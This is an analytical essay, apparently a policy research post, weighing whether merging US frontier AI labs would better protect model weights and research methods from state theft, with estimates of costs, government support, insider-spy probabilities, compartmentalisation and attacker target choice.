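The labs' own growth is weak evidence that size does not bring security by itself. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, and that a few might have begun some SL4 work. The reviews reported in December 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.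 The two security estimates came from different people using different information, so they can't show small changes, but OpenAI had not reached SL4 despite its growth. A growing lab also has to spend more just to stay at the same security level.

### Whether the leading labs can afford it

The largest labs can probably raise enough money. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its November 2026 IPO, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*. If Nevo's "tens of billions" meant $30 billion and one company had to pay all of it, the bill would equal 37% of Anthropic's share sale.

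In the example with five equal labs, each lab pays $9 billion over three years if they share nothing. That is $3 billion a year, or 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. If they share research, each lab pays $5.8 billion over the same period, which is about 4% of that revenue each year.

However, a developer can have large revenue and still have no spare cash. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI would have to pay for security with investors' money that it could otherwise spend on chips. A smaller developer might not be able to raise that money.

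*Compute in America*, a 2025 talk on building secure data centres, gives the opposing view that money is a real obstacle. The speaker said that companies would love to invest more in such centres but need "a lot of capital". The speaker also blamed slow permits, because investors risk more when nobody knows how long approval will take. The talk proposes that government speed up energy projects for data centres in return for adequate security. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes a similar exchange, but argues that companies hold back because any company that pays for strong security risks falling behind its rivals. Both proposals offer companies time, which suggests that companies are at least as short of time as of money.

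### Lost speed

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model of a 100-megawatt US data centre to estimate the cost of delay. In the model, opening three months late costs about $178 million. Opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the centre's value over its life, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost.

IFP's proposed zones are for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, 50 times as large. If the cost of delay grows in proportion, a one-year delay to such a cluster would cost $27.5 billion, about as much as Nevo's entire estimate. A three-month delay would cost $8.9 billion, almost the same as each lab's total security bill in the five-lab example. This scaling is rough because very large clusters open in stages, but delays this expensive could lead a lab to refuse to wait for shielding it could easily pay for.

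A lab that suspects an intrusion may also have to stop machines in a running cluster while it investigates, and FAI notes that the value of the lost computing time complicates the decision. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100-megawatt centre as earning nearly $200 million a month, so a one-day shutdown would cost about $6.5 million. The same shutdown at a 5-gigawatt centre would cost about $325 million.

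Merging labs does not reduce these losses, because they grow with the amount of computing power. A single project might tolerate them better, since no domestic rival could overtake it while it waited.

Researchers would lose time too. *Implications of the AI security gap* lists the likely causes: waiting for approvals, being barred from some experiments, having little access to the newest models and seeing fewer results from other teams. Staff might also enjoy the work less and become less committed to it. According to the post, safety research would probably suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of testing the most capable available model in many ways.

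Most of this burden comes with the highest levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that levels 1 and 2 for algorithmic insights impose little burden, and that a lab could probably reach level 3 while remaining recognisable as a company. Compartmentalisation and the other limits on staff would probably change how the whole organisation works only at levels 4 and 5.

Those restrictions would also reduce one of the expected benefits of a merger, which is that researchers from five labs could learn from one another's unpublished methods. Strict need-to-know rules would stop many of them from doing so. If the project relaxed the rules, more people would know each secret.

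### Lead time and scarce specialists

Extra money can do little to speed up the development of a new chip. Constructing a data centre is quicker. A typical large one in the US takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so one approved in December 2026 would open around the end of 2028. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that security features cost less when a builder includthem from the start. A merger would not make chips or buildings arrive sooner, and it could delay them if the labs postponed their orders while they negotiated.

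A shortage of specialists would support the affordability claim more strongly than a shortage of money would, because a lab can raise billions faster than anyone can train an expert in shielding or formal verification. The evidence for a shortage of specialists is indirect. Nevo wants verification tools that organisations without special expertise can use, and sees small pilot sites partly as a way to train staff. Thiergart urged security specialists to join the labs' own teams.

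The cost model also applies to staff. Suppose an SL5 design needs 60 specialists of a certain kind and only 120 exist. One project could find 60, but five labs working separately would need 300. If 48 of the 60 do research that all the labs can use, the five labs need those 48 plus 12 each, or 108 in total. Sharing that research would give all five labs enough specialists, with only 12 to spare.

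These figures are also invented, and they apply only to specialists whose work is a fixed cost. They don't apply to guards, building inspectors and vetting interviewers, because a single project would need about as many of them as separate labs with the same total number of sites and staff. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that AI will help a great deal with finding and fixing software flaws, which would ease part of the shortage.

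## What only a government can supply, and to how many labs

A lab with enough money can hire guards and engineers, but some protection depends on legal powers and secret information that no private employer has. Governments can search closed records, tap a suspected spy's phone and threaten the country that sent the spy. These powers support the case for a single project only if the government can't use them to protect many labs at once.

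### Six kinds of government help

| Kind of help | Does serving a second lab leave less for the first? | Would merging the labs reduce the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Yes | Hardly, because just as many people need them |
| Warnings about attackers | Hardly | Hardly |
| Counterintelligence | Partly | Partly |
| Red teams with state tools | Yes | Yes, once the labs share one set of systems |
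| Armed protection | Yes | Only if sites close |
| Threat of retaliation | Hardly | No |

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and deliberately lying on it is a crime. Investigators interview people who know the applicant and check the answers against government records. A lab using the SL5 Standard's vetting tiers could not search those records. Investigators have limited time, so clearing one lab's researchers can delay clearances for another's, and merging the labs would not shorten the queue.

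Warnings are much easier to share. An agency that has broken into an attacker's network may learn which software flaw the attacker plans to use, or which employee it hopes to recruit. Telling five labs takes little more effort than telling one. However, each extra recipient makes the attacker more likely to hear of the warning and change its methods, and the agency could then lose its source. The agency can remove the details that would reveal the source, but the labs then have less to act on.

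Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. A lab can monitor its own computers and offices, but it can't get a warrant to tap a phone or arrest anyone. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) describes two recent cases that involved government powers. In the first, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In the second, according to Ma, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Ma cites reports that US surveillance revealed she was passing information to Beijing. China denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board did not think company secrets had been compromised.

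Officers working on a case at one lab are not available to another. But what they learn can help both labs if the same foreign service is targeting them.

A government red team could attack a lab with tools and undisclosed software flaws like those a hostile state would use. This would be the most realistic test of SL4 or SL5 that a lab could get. Suppose a government has two suitable teams and each test takes three months. The teams can run eight tests a year, so if every lab needs two a year, they can serve only four labs. A merged project with one set of systems would need fewer tests. The need to keep tools secret also limits testing, because someone in the lab may detect a tool during a test and reveal how it works.

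Companies can hire armed guards, but they cannot station soldiers or air defences around a data centre. Troops guarding one site can't protect another.

A government can deter theft by threatening to retaliate against the attacking state, for example with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks. One announcement of this threat can cover every lab. But the threat works only if the attacker believes that the government would notice the theft, identify the thief and act. Model theft is hard to deter this way because even the owner may not notice it.

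### Hadshar's estimate of two to five labs

Rose Hadshar expected the US government to be able to provide SL4 security, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. Hadshar gave this estimate in the comments on Forethought's research note, replying to the reader who had argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest.

Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure than several, but thought the question should be whether each project is secure enough for the risks its models pose, rather than whether it is less secure than a merged one would be. Five labs at SL4 are therefore acceptable if SL4 is enough, even if a merged project could have reached SL5. If the risks require SL5, the "maybe" in Hadshar's estimate becomes the main uncertainty.

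The estimate came without a calculation. Hadshar and Davidson say in the note that they are not experts on whether the government could secure several projects, and they concede that security standards might be hard to audit. Hadshar asked the critical reader why the government could not do this for two to five projects, and got no answer in the thread.

Another reader's comment comes closest to one. This reader expected a government project to invest at least as much in security as the average AI company, whereas some companies would invest less than average and be easier to rob. The reader supposed that an attacker has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. Against three separate labs, the attacker might have to divide its effort and have only a 33% chance at each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

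1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 70%.

These numbers, which the reader called made up, give a sense of how much the government would have to achieve. To bring the combined risk down to the single project's 50%, it would have to cut the attacker's chance of success at each of the three labs to about 21%. Strict common standards would help by improving security at the least careful labs, which worry the reader most.

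### The cleared-contractor system

The United States already requires private companies that do classified work to follow government security rules and accept inspections, under the National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, runs most of the programme. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers an estimated 90% to 95% of US classified contracts, according to *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of an April 2026 report by Congress's audit office. The number of companies is smaller because one company can have several facilities.

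A government that can clear this many sites can also clear the sites of five AI labs. The programme is much weaker evidence that it could protect those labs against a top-priority state operation, because the government oversees each site only lightly. GAO reported that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA spent over $160 million on this work and had just over 470 people doing it, which is about $12,800 per facility and one staff member for every 27 facilities. Contractors pay for their own locks and guards, so total security spending is higher.

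DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews that year, enough to visit about 37% of the facilities once. It recorded 815 violations, or rule breaches that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Two years earlier it had completed only about a third of its required reviews, according to *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*. All twelve groups that GAO interviewed said a staff shortage was holding the agency back. Defence officials were considering reviewing some facilities less often, which would reduce the number of reviews required.

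If five AI labs had ten sensitive sites each, they would add only 0.4% to the number of facilities that DCSA already oversees. If the government spent a thousand times its present average on each of these 50 sites, the total would be $640 million a year. That is four times what DCSA now spends on the whole programme, but less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Staff would be harder to find than money. Two full-time inspectors per site would take 100 people, or more than a fifth of DCSA's present team. Unless the agency hired more, most of them would have to come from work on other defence contractors.

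The programme is also legally limited to companies that a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors for work requiring classified information, so a company cannot obtain a facility clearance simply because it wants better security. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and a lab's commercial model is normally the lab's own property. A lab could therefore have a cleared team working on a defence contract while keeping its most valuable weights under weaker rules. *Open Questions*, a page of the SL5 Standard, suggests classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as ways for government to help with vetting. Vetting researchers who never work on a classified contract would probably require new authority.

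### Waiting times and foreign staff

Clearances may be getting faster. In June 2026 the clearance agency said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official explained that the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then brings to a person, which suggests that the time savings come from individual steps. A complete clearance also involves interviews and a final judgement, so the claim does not mean that a researcher could be cleared within a day. But it does weaken Thiergart's 2025 objection that clearances are too slow for the AI industry.

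Faster processing would not help people who are ineligible for a clearance. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold one. Immigrants who have become citizens can apply, but close ties abroad can lengthen the investigation or lead to a refusal. If 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers were not citizens, a rule that everyone must hold a clearance would exclude nearly all of those 400. A single government project with the same rule would lose the same people, and some of them might take their knowledge to another country.

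Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to risk. A lab could look at a person's foreign contacts, finances and access to secrets instead of judging them by citizenship. But important evidence may be in another country, whose government may be the one the lab suspects. US policy on foreign staff has also been inconsistent. Khawam and Schnabel note that an export-licence order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 covered foreign persons inside the United States.

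### What the labs do for themselves

While the government decides how much to offer, the labs are hiring people who used to work for it. Ma reports figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data, on hires for counterintelligence roles:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

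Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost $16.5 million a year, which the company can easily afford. Experienced people are harder to find than the money to pay them. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, said that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". This is more direct evidence of a specialist shortage than there is for shielding or formal verification. A single project would at least keep labs from bidding against one another for the same people. But the labs also recruit from government, so their hiring could weaken the agencies whose help they would need.

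*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. It also has an advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. These people know how foreign intelligence services recruit and what an investigation should look for, but they can no longer use their old agencies' databases or surveillance powers.

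The labs are closing off their buildings too. OpenAI separates public meeting rooms from private ones and uses turnstiles and tented spaces. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers resemble the compartments of a secret programme, but they do not stop a spy the lab has hired. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more such applicants. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

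*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every US frontier lab. Public evidence is too thin to confirm such a broad claim. If it is even partly right, better checks on new applicants will come too late for some labs, and investigating existing staff becomes more urgent. Merging the labs would bring any spies already on staff into the single project.

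### US support in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive government systems, said that it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services. It said these services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". The passages quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) do not name any lab or describe what the NSA does for it. The agency may be secretly giving labs valuable warnings, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any lab has become harder to steal from.

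The NSA also wants influence over what the labs do. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking encryption at the agency's request (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The NSA was considering rules that would require clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*) but did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

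The clearance proposal is about research on codes, not protecting model weights. It still matters here because the government would vet researchers at several labs at once without merging the labs. This would also show how many of those researchers the government is willing and able to clear.

The NSA also has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing AI models. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Such tests can show that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, but they do not provide it. None of these announcements commits the government to security clearance for a lab's whole research staff, test attacks on its networks or guards for its buildings.

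Some labs may not want all of this help. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, says in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that some frontier companies might not want the kind of oversight that traditional defence companies have. Government involvement also does not guarantee secrecy. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

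### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Government help also depends on a lab's relations with the officials who provide it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

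Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

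The dispute was about whether the military could rely on Claude, not whether China could steal it. But it could affect Anthropic's protection because the NSA and DCSA both belong to the Department of Defense. A lab that loses military contracts also loses a common reason for the government to sponsor its clearances. Other agencies could still sponsor Anthropic, and the designation does not forbid the NSA from warning it about an attack. Anthropic and the NSA seem to have stayed in contact after the ruling, since one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had held back its cryptography work since October.

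If the government withheld help from one of five labs, that lab might stay near SL3 while the others moved towards SL4, even if the government had enough investigators and red teams for all five. A single project would remove the risk of unequal treatment, but its security would depend entirely on one relationship with the government. A dispute like Anthropic's could then disrupt the protection of every frontier model in the country.

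## Whether merging labs leaves fewer ways in

A single project would have only one set of computer systems to defend. As Forethought noted, this removes some ways in, but not those that come with people and buildings. How much a merger helps therefore depends on which ways in a thief is likely to use.

### What a merger removes

Each lab runs its own login system, internal network and software, and a mistake in any of them can let an attacker in. Suppose such mistakes give each of five labs an independent 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of a break-in at one or more of the labs is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A merged project with one equally good set of systems would bring this down to 5%.

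However, a break-in at the merged project could expose everything the five labs know, while a break-in at one lab exposes only that lab's share. Either way, the thief gets an average of 5% of the secrets a year. The merger clearly helps if losing any one lab's model would be about as bad as losing all five. It helps less if each further loss makes things much worse.

Labs also use much of the same outside software, which limits how many ways in a merger can remove. Suppose three labs each use 1,000 software libraries, of which 700 are common to all three and 300 are used by that lab alone. Together they depend on 700 + 3 × 300 = 1,600 different libraries. A merged project that settled on 1,000 would have 600 fewer to check, compared with 2,000 fewer if the labs had no libraries in common. The same applies to suppliers, since the labs buy chips from the same few makers.

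Merging labs does little to close other ways in. Five thousand employees have about as many laptops, phones and home networks under one employer as under five, and any employee can fall for a forged email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had experts rate how feasible various attacks on a lab's research knowledge would be. The experts thought even amateurs could manage several of them, such as using exposed passwords, deceiving staff and learning secrets from former employees.

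### The chance of a spy among the staff

Suppose that each person with access to a secret has a probability q of successfully spying in a given year, and that people act independently. The chance that none of m people does so is (1 − q)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one spy is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If q is 0.01%, or one person in 10,000, then 1,000 people give a 9.5% chance of a compromise and 5,000 people give 39%. Five separate labs of 1,000 people also have a 39% chance of at least one compromise, because the probability that all five avoid one is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the fifth power, which is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The merged project is therefore more secure only if it gives fewer people access to the secret than the five labs do in total.

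Merging labs probably leaves fewer ways to reach model weights, because some of the jobs that need direct access to them are duplicated across labs. If each of five labs needs 50 such people, there are 250 in total. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy in a given year, the chance of a spy among them is about 2.5% a year. A merged project with fewer separate models might need only 100 people, which lowers the chance to about 1%.

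The risk grows with time as it does with staff numbers. Over five years, the chance of a betrayal among 5,000 people rises from 39% to 92%. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who co-edited a book on insider threats, says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that betrayal is unlikely on any one day but likely in the long run.

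Nobody has published a measured value of q for AI labs. The nearest estimates come from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which uses nearly the same formula to work out how long large groups can keep a secret. Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used that to calculate a yearly leak rate per person.

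| Exposed secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person | Yearly chance for 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance programme PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 2% |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 2% |
| Flawed FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula above to Grimes's rates. The assumed 0.01% falls inside the range, but the range is so wide that it hardly constrains the answer. Grimes deliberately overstated how many people knew each secret, which makes the rates too low. But all three secrets came out, and excluding secrets that were kept makes the rates too high. The people who exposed them were mostly whistleblowers, who wanted the public to know, whereas a spy tries to keep the theft hidden and may have a foreign government's help.

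### Comparing a merged project with one lab or with all of them

The equal result for five labs and one project assumes that merging doesn't change the total number of staff. A reader of Forethought's note questioned its suggestion that a large project could have more ways in than several labs. The reader argued that, for a fixed amount of resources, merging should leave fewer ways in, since there would be one set of software libraries to check instead of three. The reader accepted that a big project might well have more ways in than a single lab, but thought this was the wrong comparison.

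The reply agreed that the right comparison was with all the labs together, and gave an example in which merging leads to growth. The government merges three labs of 100 employees each to beat China and funds the project heavily, so it grows to 1,000 people. With q at 0.01%, the yearly chance of a spy rises from 3% across the three labs to 9.5% in the merged project.

The reader is right if a merger only pools what the labs already have, and the reply is right if the merger also brings a large expansion. The remaining dispute is about how large the labs would have become on their own. If they would also have grown to 1,000 people between them, the difference disappears.

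A faster project would also have to keep its secrets for less time before reaching a given level of capability. If 1,000 people need two years to build a model that 300 people would build in six, the chance of a spy over the whole project is 18% for the larger group and 16% for the smaller one. The extra staff then add little risk per model, although the defenders have four fewer years to prepare.

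Growth can also change q, because pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), by Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn, discusses this problem for guards at nuclear plants and cites some evidence that it occurred at US plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the 700 new people in the example were twice as likely to be spies as the original 300, the yearly chance would be 16% instead of 9.5%. Government vetting might lower q.

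Bunn was replying to an article by Sagan, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which argued that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. One reason is that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, and another is that people may try less hard when they expect colleagues to do the job. In one of Sagan's examples, each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, and a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each extra guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by only 5% of its current level, protection rises to almost 100%. No public data showed which assumption was more accurate, so Bunn suggested using mock attacks to find out.

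Bunn also pointed out that a larger staff makes it easier to require two people for every critical task. This is a minor advantage for frontier labs, because a lab with 1,000 employees already has enough people. It matters more for a small developer where only a few people understand its systems.

### Compartments

An organisation can limit what one spy can take by dividing its work into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how this works at each of their five security levels by following one request through an imaginary lab. One team there has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

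- Without any precautions, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.
- At level 1, the lab's systems are encrypted and logged, but Chen can still open the other team's files and read everything.
- At level 2, Chen asks a manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary that leaves out the method itself.
- At level 3, each compartment has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. Software records the summary as it crosses from one to the other and raises an alert because this is the first such transfer.
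- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify its source if it leaked.
- At level 5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings and Chen does not know who is on the other team. An administrator relays the request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical drive.

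A question that took one message now takes several people's time, and so does every follow-up. Chen also never sees the method, so she cannot spot mistakes in it or suggest improvements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the level 5 rule against working in two of the most sensitive compartments to be especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine findings from different areas.

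The insider formula shows what this buys. The table divides the same 5,000 people in different ways and keeps q at 0.01%.

| Arrangement | People who can reach a given secret | Yearly chance that a spy reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| One project, no compartments | 5,000 | 39% |
| Five labs, no compartments | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Five labs, two compartments each | 500 | 4.9% |
| One project, ten compartments | 500 | 4.9% |

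The chance that a spy gets hold of something is 39% in every row, but the amount at risk differs greatly. Rival labs already keep their methods from one another, so merging them without compartments would remove that protection. The merged project would need five compartments to restore it. With ten, it would do better than labs that have no internal compartments, but those labs can set up compartments too.

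Even in a well-divided project, some people can see across the divisions, such as leaders and system administrators. If there were 50 of them, the chance of a spy among them would be 0.5% a year, and that spy could take everything. The head of a separate lab has no such access to rival labs' secrets.

However, a merged project might be easier to divide into compartments. Splitting a lab of 1,000 people into ten groups leaves 100 in each, and a specialist whom several groups need would have to work in more than one. A project of 5,000 could put 500 people in each group and have enough specialists for all of them. It could also more easily afford the several isolated buildings that level 5 may require.

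A merged project might equally use compartments less, because they would slow the joint research that a merger is meant to speed up. Project leaders under pressure for results could grant exceptions until most people had access to most things. Compartments also don't stop spies from leaking the secrets they already work with, as happened in the Manhattan Project.

At level 5, the compartments would also bring back some of the ways in that merging removes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the most sensitive compartments to have separate suppliers and no shared network, so that an attacker who breaks into one learns nothing about the others and must mount a new operation against each. A project organised this way would again have several networks and sets of suppliers to defend.

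### Methods that cannot be kept in one place

Compartments matter most for algorithmic insights because a lab cannot lock these up as it can its weights. From its second security level upwards, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops. Researchers could hardly confine methods to servers, since they discuss them, write them down and remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It reshaped the field, yet someone could have revealed it in a phone call or a chat at a party.

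The study draws on 20 specialists, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. They were most worried about human contact, including elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards the information they want. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details are secret. Most of the specialists came from security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. The group was therefore well placed to judge how attackers work, but less able to judge how much research a lab would lose by restricting its staff.

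A stolen method is useful for longer than a stolen model, because the thief can apply it to every model they train afterwards if they have the computing power and engineers to do so. If the labs merged, one successful operation could take all their methods. Suppose that each of five labs has a different technique that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and that the gains multiply when the techniques are combined. Robbing one lab would make the thief's training 1.5 times as efficient, while robbing the merged project would make it about 7.6 times (1.5⁵) as efficient. The merger makes little difference if the labs have all discovered much the same techniques, because a thief could then get nearly as much from any one of them.

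AI tools could weaken the divisions inside a merged project. A coding assistant that can read an organisation's whole codebase may suggest code to employees who aren't allowed to open the original files. At a separate lab, this exposes that lab's methods to its own staff. In a merged project, one assistant could expose the methods of all five former labs to 5,000 people, unless each compartment had a separate one.

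Security would also depend on how the government carried out the merger. If it kept only the leading lab and closed four others with 1,000 people each, up to 4,000 people who knew valuable methods would need new jobs, and no security team would be watching most of them. Combining the staff would avoid this. It would also stop people from carrying methods between rival American labs when they change jobs, although they could still leave for a foreign lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements and exit procedures for people who leave, but those people would still remember what they learned.

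## When the least protected lab decides what an attacker can get

A thief who wants one frontier model can choose which lab to rob. The weakest-lab claim depends on the thief always choosing the easiest. If so, precautions at four labs do little to stop the thief from getting a model while a fifth lab is careless. But the easiest lab to rob may have a poor model, and the thief may be able to download an equally good one for free.

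### The chance of at least one theft

A large intelligence service may not have to choose, because it can attack every lab at once. If the attempts are independent, the formula for spies among the staff also gives its chance of robbing at least one of n labs, with p as its yearly chance of success at each:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five labs each have a 10% risk of theft, the chance that at least one is robbed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. By this measure, a single project would do worse than the five labs only if its risk were more than four times that of each lab. The 41% figure would be lower if the labs shared flaws, because they would then tend to fail together.

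The labs' risks may also differ. If four labs each have a 5% risk of theft and a fifth has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.7, or 43%. Eliminating the risk at the four safer labs would reduce this only to 30%, while lowering the fifth lab's risk to 5% would reduce it to 23%.

This result favours the weakest-lab claim, but the formula counts the theft of any model as equally bad.

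### How an attacker chooses a target

An attacker with only one skilled team has to weigh the value of each lab's model against the chance of getting it. The expected gain from attacking a lab is p × v, where p is the chance of getting its model and v is the model's value to the attacker. The table uses invented numbers for three labs.

| Lab | Value of its model | Chance of success | Expected gain |
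|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Follower | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Laggard | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The attacker targets the follower, although an attempt on the laggard is three times as likely to succeed. An attacker who tried all three labs would have a 93% chance of stealing at least one model, but only about a one in three chance of getting the leader's or the follower's.

Attack costs can change the attacker's choice. If attacking the follower costs 10 in the same units and attacking the laggard costs 0.5, the net gain is 8 from the follower and 8.5 from the laggard, so the laggard becomes the better target.

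Leaving costs aside, better security at the laggard alone would achieve nothing, because the attacker would target the follower. If the follower cut its risk from 30% to 10%, the attacker's expected gain there would fall to 6, and the attacker would turn to the laggard. To leave the attacker nothing better than the leader's 5, the follower would have to cut its risk to about 8%, but the laggard would only have to reach 50%. A merged project with a model worth 100 and the leader's security would also offer the attacker 5. In this example, a government could match the benefit of a merger by holding each lab to a standard suited to the value of its model.

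That changes if the attacker only needs a model above some threshold. Suppose a criminal group wants a model that can break into ordinary company networks on its own, and has no use for anything better. If the leader's and follower's models can do this and the laggard's can't, they are worth 100, 100 and 0 to the group, and the expected gains from theft are 5, 30 and 0. Once the laggard's model can do it too, the expected gain from robbing the laggard rises to 90. Every lab would then need the leader's level of protection.

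The least protected lab determines what an attacker can get when the attacker needs only one copy of a model and the labs' models are about equally useful to it. The models may be equally useful because they are nearly equal in ability, or because several labs have passed the same danger threshold. These conditions fit a criminal group better than a state that wants to overtake the leading lab, since the state gains from every further improvement.

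### How far apart the labs are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score for each AI model. The table shows some of these scores for models released by mid-June 2026, and whether each model's company published the weights.

| Company | Model | Score | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | No |
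| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155 | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153 | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 153 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 150 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149 | No |

Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the ranking of companies with close scores is unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top, so a thief choosing between them would have had good reason to pick the one with weaker security. Google and Meta were far enough behind that they would have been better targets only if their security was noticeably weaker.

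AI models don't hold the lead for long. GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

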